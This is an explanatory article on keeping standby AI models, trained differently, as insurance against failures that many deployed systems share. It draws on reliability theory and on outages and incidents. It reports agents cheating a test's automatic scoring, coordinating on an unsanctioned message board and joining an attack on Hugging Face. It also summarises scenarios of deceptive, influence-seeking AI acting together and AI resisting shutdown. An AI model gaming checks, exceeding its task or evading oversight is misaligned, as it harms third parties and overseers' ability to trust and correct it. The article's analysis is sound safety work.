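# Keeping a reserve of independently trained AI models as insurance against common-mode failure

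## What is a reserve of independently trained models, and where does the idea come from?

A reserve of independently trained AI models is a proposed safeguard for societies that depend on a small number of AI systems. Developers or governments would train several capable models differently from the ones in daily use, keep them out of service, and switch to them if the ones in daily use failed. The reserve would insure against common-mode failure, an engineering term for several components failing at once from a shared cause.

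Suppose a thousand services run on one model. A hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, a bank uses it to screen payments, a ministry uses it to sort letters, and several hundred software firms have built products on it. Then someone finds a kind of input that makes the model ignore its instructions. The services have different owners, but they all run copies of the same model, so they all have the flaw, and starting another copy does not help. The operators can keep using a model they know is faulty, stop the service, or switch to a different model, if they have one that can do the work.

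Something close to this happened in June 2026, although the services stopped for a legal reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a US export control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that the company had to disable both for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It had seen the technique expose only a few minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, as Schenck reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers had something to fall back on. By the company's account, the flaw itself did little damage and the interruption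 came from withdrawing the models, so a safeguard against shared flaws also has to cover withdrawal.

The reserve is a set of standby models that do no ordinary work until the active models, those now used in deployed systems, fail. The standby models are trained differently from the active models, and whoever assembles the reserve chooses them for low error correlation with the active models. Error correlation measures how far two models' errors fall on the same cases, where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete overlap.

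The purpose of training models differently is to make them fail on different inputs. Two models from rival companies may still go wrong on the same inputs, which makes one a poor backup for the other. A reserve model that makes more mistakes overall, but seldom the same ones as the active model, may be better insurance, because its value as a backup depends on the probability that it fails given that the active model has failed.

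### Weights, training and kinds of failure

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Copying the weights copies the model, including its flaws. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Post-training is everything after that, including training from human preferences and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Post-training shapes much of a model's alignment, meaning how far it does what its developers and users intend. A flaw can enter at either stage. Two models can share their pre-training but differ in their post-training, so models can be more or less independent of each other.

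Common-mode failure differs from contagion, in which failure spreads from one component to another. For example, contagion occurs when one AI agent writes faulty code and a second agent builds on it. If both agents write the same faulty code because they run on the same model, that is a common-mode failure. Keeping a model on standby gives some protection against contagion, because a model that is out of service takes no input from the failing systems, but it doesn't protect against a flaw the model has had since its training.

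Redundancy means having more components than the job needs, while diversity means having components that differ in ways that affect how they fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) borrows a finer distinction from ecology, between functional diversity, which widens the range of things a group can do, and response diversity, which is variation in how members with the same job react to a disturbance. Response diversity is the kind that lets redundancy absorb a shock. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* applies the point to teams of AI agents, where agents on the same underlying model tend to share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

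A related term is algorithmic monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against concluding from a quick analogy with farming that algorithmic monoculture is bad. They examine objections about people being shut out of jobs or loans everywhere at once, about people's agency and their chances of gaming the system, and about the information lost when nobody tries another method. They doubt that monoculture raises the risk of being shut out everywhere. Simultaneous failure is a separate objection, and the case for a reserve has to rest on evidence about how AI models fail.

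### Arrangements that resemble a reserve

Organisations already keep several kinds of backup for AI systems, and most of them leave out at least one of the three features.

The simplest reserve is a stored copy of the same weights, which guards against deletion, corruption or a fire in the data centre. Guidance on AI redundancy often refers to something like this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of guiding questions for recruiters who must comply with the EU's AI Act, includes the question of where they keep redundant copies of critical models. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends several "identical—or functionally equivalent" components in parallel. The words "functionally equivalent" allow for a different model but do not require one.

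Running the same model with a second cloud provider protects against an outage at the first, but the model still makes the same mistakes. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists a similar pattern for components, called *Homogeneous Redundancy*, and gives Tesla's driving computer as an example. The computer has two AI chips and acts only when their outputs match. Comparing the outputs reveals a fault in one chip, but not an error in software that both chips run, such as misreading a road sign.

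An earlier version kept for rollback differs from the active model, so it can fix a flaw that the latest update introduced. In *AI in Government* (2025), the blogger prue gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became excessively agreeable after the company began using users' up and down votes as a training signal. But successive versions usually share much of their data and method, and rolling back won't remove a flaw that was already in the earlier version.

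In a voting ensemble, several models answer every case and the most common answer wins. Tieman and Markou pick groups of five models that are likely to share few wrong answers, which comes close to the reserve's third feature. But every member of an ensemble runs on every case, so the operator pays to run them all, and all are exposed to any attack or bad data that reaches the system. Voting corrects errors that most members do not share, while a reserve is for when the operators no longer trust the active models.

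Two commercial practices come closer to such a reserve. The technology writer Judith Myerson advises companies to let a primary machine-learning model fail over to a standby so that users notice no interruption, but she does not ask for the standby to be trained differently. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests replacing a bank's model with the next-highest-scoring model from a different provider, as long as the gap between their Elo ratings, which are built from head-to-head comparisons, is acceptable. This rule is sensible for an outage, the case it mainly addresses, but it may pick a poor substitute when the problem is a shared flaw, because a model's score reflects how often it is right and doesn't show where it goes wrong.

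| Arrangement | On standby | Different training | Chosen for low error correlation | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy of the weights | Yes | No | No | Loss or corruption of files |
| Same model, second cloud provider | Often | No | No | Outage at one provider |
| Earlier version for rollback | Yes | In part | No | Flaw from the latest update |
| Voting ensemble | No | Usually | Sometimes | Errors that most members do not share |
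| Next-best model from another provider | Yes | Usually | No | Outage or withdrawal of a model |
| Reserve of independently trained models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flaw common to the active models |

### The arguments behind the idea

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known account of how automated systems might fail together and leave people unable to recover. He argues that machine learning searches through a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these might aim at influence for its own sake, and they would score well because good performance is a way to gain influence. Such systems would make themselves useful for a time. Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", and the systems would then have less reason to behave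 well.

Christiano expects the breakdown to come at a moment of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would respond badly to the shock and make it worse. Conditions would then become even less like those the other systems were trained on, and more of them would fail. He writes that withstanding this would probably take a large and expensive effort to reduce people's dependence on brittle machines.

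A reserve would be a more modest effort of that kind. It would keep the dependence on AI but reduce the dependence on any one way of making it. In Christiano's scenario, a reserve has two weak points. A cascade of failures that makes the world unlike the active models' training data may also make it unlike the reserve's. And if ordinary training tends to produce influence-seeking systems, some reserve models may seek influence too, and comparing the models' everyday errors would not reveal this.

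Christiano described correlated failure, and in 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave reasons to expect failures to be correlated. Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be alike, especially in their alignment, so that either all are aligned to about the same degree or all are misaligned. The reasons are mostly economic. Training a model costs far more than running it, so whoever has trained one can deploy many copies cheaply. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that model than to train their own. Those that do train their own, such as a government with security concerns, will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use the first advanced systems to help build later ones, which will tend to inherit the first systems' alignment, whether good or bad. Smaller developers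 willing to take more risks will enter later, with models too far behind to matter much.

If this is right, the first advanced system matters a great deal, because its alignment largely determines that of its successors. People also couldn't rely on a well-aligned system to restrain a misaligned one, since the two would rarely exist at the same time. Hubinger also thought a warning was less likely, because similar deceptive systems could all wait and then act together at a moment that left no chance of recovery.

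Of the objections other researchers raised to the argument, the most important for a reserve was that "homogeneous" means little unless one specifies in what respect systems are alike. Systems might share algorithms but differ in the data used for fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general model to a task, and alignment might depend heavily on that fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged.

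A second objection was that similarity does not guarantee cooperation. Humans are built very much alike and still fail to coordinate, and even identical systems could conflict if each wanted things for itself. Hubinger accepted that AI systems might have such preferences, but expected the systems to be much more alike than people are. The critics also argued that people could get early warning of a problem even if systems were similar. For example, an incompetent system might get caught deceiving someone, or a researcher might demonstrate the problem. If people can learn from such events and correct course, later systems need not share the faults of earlier ones. Hubinger replied that organisations often keep copying a method after others have shown it to be unsafe.

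Later support came from machine learning theory. Part of a network's expected error is variance, the amount by which networks from separate training runs differ in their predictions. Several studies found that variance rises and then falls as networks grow, so very large networks should make more similar predictions. These results concern prediction error in simplified settings, so they are only weak evidence that such networks would share goals.

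The cost of a reserve depends on who is right about fine-tuning. If the critics are right, a developer could make useful reserve models fairly cheaply by giving an existing pre-trained model a different post-training. If Hubinger is right, such models would keep the most important flaw, and a real reserve would need separate pre-training runs with different methods. Hubinger expects companies to avoid that expense, so someone would have to fund it deliberately.

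In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant proposed a remedy for correlated failures based on two rules from distributed systems, the branch of computing concerned with many machines working as one. The rules are that individual components will fail, and that surviving this requires adding redundancy and making the failures less correlated. The participant argued that alignment failures are as inevitable as software bugs, so the same rules apply, and that the drift towards a few base models makes things worse. In the example given, a fault might lead an AI controlling an army to stage a coup, and a mixture of AI systems with different faults could prevent it, provided that such systems existed. The participant wanted competition among several proprietary and open models, with government support if necessary. Another participant answered that the cost of training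 and testing, the shared software tools and the pricing power of the leading firm all favour monopoly. Both were discussing systems that work side by side, and neither proposed holding some in reserve.

### Has anyone proposed such a reserve?

No published proposal appears to include all three features, and no organisation is known to keep such a reserve. The idea combines the arguments above, and several published proposals contain parts of it.

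*Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (2018) presents an early version of the idea. In its story, police close a highway because of a wildfire near Los Angeles. Thousands of identical self-driving cars find the same way round the closure and drive into the fire, because nobody had trained them to recognise sheets of flame. In a second version, a cheap, unreliable car of another make breaks down and blocks the road, and the cars behind it turn away in time. The paper recommends legal measures, similar to antitrust law, to ensure a minimum number of independent systems in large-scale uses such as transport. The story illustrates how an inferior component can be valuable because it is different, although the rescue also depends on the luck of where the car breaks down.

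For governments, prue recommends buying a portfolio of different models and comparing their outputs before critical decisions. As a precedent, prue cites the US Defense Department's policy, from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two plants must be able to make each critical chip. The precedent fits only in part, because a second factory for the same chip secures the supply but reproduces any error in the design. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) goes further towards real difference by proposing to monitor how similar models are and to subsidise systems that depart from the mainstream. However, it addresses the narrowing of knowledge as models learn from one another's output, and the subsidised systems would be in use rather than held in reserve.

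Other proposals would keep AI models in reserve without choosing them for their independence. After the suspension of Fable 5, The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) called for a nationally controlled model and compared the need to Australia's strategic fuel reserve. The article accepts that the model would be weaker than the best foreign ones, as a reserve model might be. But its aim is to protect against a foreign government cutting off access, and a national model trained in the usual way would do that while sharing the usual flaws. Yuin Labs' *Termites*, an essay on a small website, suggests an archive of AI models, like a seed vault, to preserve them rather than to use them in an emergency.

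The philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai come closest to stating this idea in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They ask whether the techniques that developers use to make AI safe would fail under the same conditions, in which case combining them adds little. They add that it is also useful to keep alignment methods "in reserve" in case circumstances change. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method ready that makes such resistance less likely. Dung and Mai would reserve methods rather than models, so a developer who turned to one in a crisis would still have to train a model with it. A reserve of finished models would remove that delay, but developers would have to train them before knowing whether they would be needed.

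## How do deployed AI systems come to fail at the same time?

Deployed AI systems can fail together in five ways. They may depend on the same infrastructure, run the same weights, have similar training, or face the same difficult input or attack. A fault may also spread from one system to another. Real incidents often combine several of these, and a reserve model helps with only some of them. For example, independent training doesn't help if a fire in a data centre stops both the active model and the reserve.

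In November 2026 the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published *The AI resilience challenge*, based on 36 interviews with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes two causes of simultaneous failure, concentration and correlation. Concentration means that organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that apparently separate systems share data, architecture or decision logic and fail in similar ways, even without a common provider or an outage.

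A company can look for concentration by asking suppliers what their products run on. Correlation is harder to see, and Zurich expects it to show up as a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits at organisations with no obvious link. The report relies on expert opinion, mostly from inside one insurer. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study identifies vulnerabilities but does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

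### Shared infrastructure

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) cited a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the number at 80 to 100 and describes several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the cars' emergency buttons brought no effective help.

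According to the same article, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. This triggered a safety rule that makes a car stop where it is when it cannot continue normally. The rule is reasonable for one faulty car on a quiet street, but when dozens of cars stopped at once on the city's ring roads, they blocked traffic.

Recovery took months. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day, and China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, as S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that the authorisations were in force again by late July. In early August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that customers could call cars in three districts. The restart was partial. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026)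 described completed rides in one district and long waits with no car in another. As of early September, Baidu had not published the exact cause or its fixes, so it had not confirmed the explanation about the lost cloud connection.

If that explanation is right, a differently trained driving model would have helped only if it ran inside the car and could pull over to the roadside without the cloud. A second copy of the existing model that could do this would have helped as much, since nothing suggests that the model drove badly. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, addresses this weakness by requiring the onboard system to keep control when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

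For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to run the reserve in other data centres, with separate power and network connections. Buying from several suppliers does not guarantee this separation, because their products may run on the same cloud or call the same underlying model. Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) describes growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a source of accumulation risk, the danger that one event produces claims on many policies.

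### Identical weights

When many services run the same weights, a developer can introduce a fault into all of them with one update. The change that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable reached users this way. The St. Gallen and Zurich report gives a larger example from ordinary software. In 2024, a faulty update to a cybersecurity product disabled about 8.5 million devices around the world. AI was not directly involved, but the fault spread in the same way, through an update to many copies of the same software.

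A differently trained reserve is well suited to this kind of failure because it has different weights and does not receive the update. Rolling back to an earlier version would also fix a recent fault and would cost far less, so the reserve is worth more when the flaw is old or of unknown age.

Identical weights also undermine the way insurers spread their risks. An insurer that covers a hospital in Spain and a bank in Canada normally treats their losses as independent, because no storm or earthquake hits both. If both run the same model, one flaw can produce two claims. A white paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, compares such failures with natural catastrophes, which have clearer limits in place and time. A report by the broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance firm Armilla, covered by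 Asia Insurance Review, adds that the risk may grow when the same foundation model serves several modalities, such as text and images. Both documents describe a potential loss, and their arguments don't depend on one having already happened.

### Similar training

Two models with different weights can still share a flaw if their developers used similar data, designs and methods. Benchmark tests show overlapping errors across developers' models, but a clear public case of deployed models failing together for this reason is hard to find. The St. Gallen and Zurich report's example, the 2024 outage, is one of concentration. Failures from shared flaws may be rare, or they may go unnoticed because companies seldom compare their AI systems' mistakes with those of other companies, or both.

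The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, explains why even a single company might miss a simultaneous failure among its AI agents. It uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the failure of a whole group of agents through a shared weakness, and lists it among six kinds of failure specific to multi-agent systems. An unusual case or a hostile prompt triggers the same error in every agent. Because they all return the same wrong answer with high confidence, the answer appears to the person supervising them to have been checked successfully.

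Suppose a company has one agent prepare payments and a second agent approve them. A supplier sends an invoice in an unfamiliar layout, and both agents read the tax number as the amount due. The second agent approves the wrong payment, and the company's records show what looks like an independent check. A third agent with similar training would probably approve the payment too.

Someone has to notice a failure before switching to a reserve model. The stationary cars in Wuhan were easy to see, but a wrong answer that every agent supports has no such visible sign. The Gradient Institute therefore advises supervisors to treat unanimous agreement as a possible warning when a case is ambiguous or new. It also recommends checks by people, fixed rules and models with a meaningfully different training history. A reserve model could do some of that checking on stored samples of the active models' work,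 without taking over any of their tasks.

The St. Gallen and Zurich report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. The first and mildest zone contains limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover. The second contains risks with an identifiable cause that can strike many companies at once. A faulty update to a popular model would fit there. The third contains errors that are hard to understand and have unclear liability. The fourth contains systemic risks whose size and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance. Failures from similar training seem to belong in the last two zones, since an investigator may find no common supplier and no single event to blame.

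Changes in adoption, controls and the ability to recover can move risks between zones. Zurich advises organisations to map their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and to test whether they can override AI decisions, keep critical work going or switch to an alternative. A tested reserve would improve the ability to recover, but an ordinary switching drill shows only that the alternative starts and does the normal work. An alternative that shares the active model's flaw could pass the drill and still fail in the emergency.

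The report also suggests watching the insurance market, since rising premiums, lower coverage limits and new exclusions may show that a risk is becoming unmanageable. So far the signs are mild. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters article reporting that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI and were not adding exclusions. For especially large losses, the report raises the possibility of public-private schemes like those for terrorism and natural catastrophes. A government that underwrites such losses would have a financial reason to help pay for a reserve.

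### A shared input or attack

The best-documented mass stoppage of driverless cars happened during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, and it began with an input that the whole fleet received. The blackout affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo (2026), which runs the city's driverless taxi fleet, told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

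This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots. It resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops there that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help for two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and staff or others retrieved the rest manually. The count overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating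 the real world* (2025).

So the driving system usually worked, and the trouble arose because many cars needed the same human help at once. In an invented example, 800 cars each request help once every 100 minutes, and each request takes one minute to answer. About eight assistants are busy at any moment, so a staff of 20 is ample. If a blackout makes every car request help after each five minutes of driving, the 20 assistants can still answer only 20 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer about once every 40 minutes and spends roughly 34 of those minutes waiting.

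Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the operator manages each car separately. At a hearing in March 2026, city officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In its filing, Waymo mentioned two cases it knew of in which emergency workers had moved its cars themselves. The company apologised at the hearing and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

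Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment. A different driving model might have asked for confirmation less often, but if it followed the same rule, its requests would have joined the same queue. Waymo's remedies keep the cars' basic approach. They include an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way for staff to mark a blackout area, so that the cars have more information and ask less. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks. A fleet that depends on remote staff needs a plan for losing contact with them, whichever model drives the cars.

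An attack differs from a blackout because the attacker chooses the input. Someone who wants to disrupt many services will look for a prompt that works on as many models as possible. Differences in training may make that search harder, and keeping the reserve out of service stops the attacker from practising on it. This advantage shrinks once the reserve is deployed. The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how one technique can raise doubts about every copy of a model.

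### Contagion between agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in the same forbidden activity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used a shared, unsanctioned message board, mainly to work together on cheating the test's automatic scoring. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in the main period of the attack quickly joined the attack.

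Contact between the agents clearly played a part. They shared findings and assigned one another tasks, and agents that arrived during the attack quickly joined it. But many had started looking for ways to cheat before exchanging any messages, usually because the test had accidentally given them an impossible task. This suggests they already shared a disposition to cheat. They also ran on more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI model, so identical weights cannot fully explain their shared behavior. Similar training might explain it, since the same developer made these models.

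In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, which is more troubling than if they had simply failed to understand the rules. They said they joined because the results would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers", an inclination that a reserve model would have to lack.

The 90% figure describes agents that were already using the board, a small minority of all those launched. It does not show how many of the others would have joined if they had found it. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity.

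Nobody ran another developer's model in the same conditions, so the incident doesn't show whether a differently trained reserve would have joined in. While on standby, the reserve would have had no contact with the group, but deploying it in the same computing environment would have exposed it to the messages already there. Operators would therefore need to isolate or rebuild that environment before switching, and even then a reserve with the same inclinations might start the same behavior again.

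### Correlated models in finance

In financial markets, AI systems that make similar decisions can set off a spreading sell-off even if they never communicate and each works as its owner intended. Suppose many funds use models that interpret a piece of bad news in the same way, and all the funds sell the same bonds. The price falls, every fund's model takes in the lower price, and the models recommend further sales.

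In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that greater use of AI in trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also considered a slower danger, that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned in its 2024 annual economic report that reliance on the same algorithms could worsen herding and fire sales. Neither institution was reporting a crisis that AI had caused.

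A reserve of models is more useful against failures that develop slowly than against fast ones. A bank that discovers a flaw in its credit model has time to bring in a different model and reassess its loans, though it may already have made many bad loans. A fire sale can be over before anyone has decided to switch models, and a single fund that switches cannot stop the others from selling. To prevent a fire sale, the models that funds are already using would have to differ from one another.

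## How much protection can a backup give when failures are correlated?

The protection a backup gives depends on how often it fails on the same cases as the model it replaces. A case here is one piece of work, such as one patient's notes to summarise. Suppose for now that the operators notice every failure of the active model and pass the case to the reserve model at once. The work then goes wrong only if both models fail on it. The chance of that follows from the definition of conditional probability, as Rausand explains for machine parts in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides:

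P(both fail) = P(active fails) × P(reserve fails, given that active has failed)

The last factor is the conditional failure rate. If failures are independent, this equals the reserve's ordinary failure rate, so the chance that the main model and the reserve both fail is the product of their ordinary failure rates.

Suppose the active model fails on 1 case in 1,000 and the reserve on 1 in 500. If their failures are independent, both fail on 2 cases in a million. If the reserve instead fails on 30% of the cases the active model gets wrong, both fail on 300 in a million. The reserve is still useful because it gets the other 70% right, but an operator who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of double failures by a factor of 150.

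Testing the reserve alone would not reveal the difference, because its overall failure rate is 1 in 500 either way. The relevant figure is the share of the active model's failures on which the reserve also fails. Measuring the overlap as a share of the reserve's failures instead would give 15%, which is half the relevant figure.

A low error correlation can be misleading when failures are rare. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, count each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, and take the correlation between the two models' scores. In the example above, this correlation is only about 0.21, even though the models fail together 150 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With a correlation of 0.01, they would still fail together about eight times as often. Reliable models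 that failed independently would so rarely fail together that even a slight overlap in their failures easily exceeds the expected number.

### Why separate training is not enough

Two models from entirely separate training runs can still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, shows why this happens with programs written by separate teams, and the same reasoning applies to AI models.

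Imagine that a developer could repeat one training method thousands of times and get a slightly different model each time. The difficulty of a case, written θ, is the share of those models that would fail on it. Now pick two of the models at random. On any single case they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ × θ. Averaging over all the cases that come in gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

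where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from case to case. The first term on the right is what independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise the two models fail together more often than independence predicts, even though neither run influenced the other.

For example, suppose each model's chance of failing, θ, is 0.001 on 99% of cases and 0.5 on the remaining 1%. A single model then fails on about 0.6% of cases. If failures were independent, both models would fail on about 36 cases in a million, but they actually both fail on about 2,500, or 70 times as many. This is because once the first model has failed, there is an 83% chance that the case is one of the hard ones, which raises the second model's chance of failing from 0.6% to about 42%.

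A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that models fail independently. Suppose the developer improves the method until its models never fail on the easy cases but still fail as often as before on the hard ones. Every model is now better, but the conditional failure rate rises from 42% to 50% because all the remaining failures are on cases that are hard for every model.

### Deliberately different methods

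Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs from two different development methods. Each method, A and B, now has its own difficulty for each case. The chance that one model from each method fails is

E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When the covariance is negative, the two models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

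Suppose methods A and B both have the same difficulties as in the earlier example, but a different 1% of cases is hard for each. Each model still fails on 0.6% of cases, but both fail together on only about 11 cases in a million, a third of what independence predicts. But if just a tenth of each method's hard cases are also hard for the other, double failures rise to about 260 in a million, seven times what independence predicts.

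In their review *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in advance for a real application, so nobody should count on one. They considered a positive covariance more likely, but using different methods helps even then. The probability that both members of a mixed pair fail is the average of the probabilities for an A pair and a B pair, minus half the mean squared difference between θA and θB, so it is never higher than that average. If the two methods are equally reliable but tend to fail on different cases, the mixed pair is better than either matched pair.

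This guarantee weakens when one method is worse than the other. Littlewood and colleagues note that a program built by method A can be better paired with a second program built by A than with one built by a very different but unreliable method. But two methods that are both inferior to A and B may make the best pair if they differ enough from each other. Neither a high score nor being unusual is therefore a good reason on its own to put a model in the reserve.

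Differences in testing can also help. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996), Littlewood describes manufacturers that make parts to the same design but test them under different stresses, so each removes parts with different weaknesses. By analogy, two developers could look for different kinds of flaw before releasing their models, although they would have to not share some of their test cases.

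All these results are averages over the many programs or models that a method might produce. How often both models in an actual pair fail together depends on the covariance between those two models' failures, so the pair may do much better or much worse than average. Whoever assembles a reserve can take advantage of this variation by training several candidates and keeping the one whose failures overlap least with the active model's. Theory can guide the search for a good candidate, but only measurement can show that a particular one is good.

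### The beta factor

Engineers usually allow for shared causes with a simpler method, the beta-factor model, which came out of risk studies of nuclear plants and similar equipment. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that hit every similar component at once. The rest affect that component alone. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), a guide for the US nuclear regulator, splits a component's failure probability Q into βQ, the probability that a shared cause disables the whole group, and (1 − β)Q, the probability that the component fails by itself.

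If two emergency pumps each fail on 1 demand in 100, and a tenth of those failures come from causes that stop both pumps (β = 0.1), then shared causes stop both on 1,000 of every million demands. Separate faults coincide on another 81. The total is about 11 times the 100 expected if the pumps failed independently. Adding a third pump of the same type removes nearly all the coincidences but none of the shared failures, so about 1,001 remain. The same applies to copies of a model, but for a flaw in the weights β is close to 1, so even the second copy adds almost no protection.

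Estimates of β for hardware vary widely. Littlewood cites a range of 0.07 to 0.4, based on scanty data. Rausand reports that a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.005 and 0.1, depending on the type of part. A developer would have no good reason to use either range for AI models, since neither was derived from them.

The method also has two weaknesses that matter for AI. It assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group, although real ones often leave some members working. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick found the results only slightly pessimistic for groups of up to three or four, and more so for larger ones. The more serious weakness is that engineers usually hold β constant as components improve. Littlewood warns that shared faults may differ in kind from individual ones, so reliability work could remove the individual faults and leave the shared ones.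 β would then rise as the components improved, much as the conditional failure rate did when the developer fixed only the easy cases.

### The effective number of models

With more than two models, it is useful to ask how many independent ones they are worth. If N models have errors of equal size and any two have error correlation ρ, their effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging. The average of N correlated estimates is about as accurate as the average of the effective number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent models, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many models the developer adds.

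Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how correlated models' errors are on questions whose answers people can only estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Thirty answers from the same model were worth about 1.1 independent ones, and thirty from different models about 1.65. The pattern fits the theory of Eckhardt and Lee. On any given question, repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average error. The correlation arose because all the answers to some questions erred in the same direction. These were fairly small models on one kind of task, so the figures do not predict how a reserve of leading models would perform.

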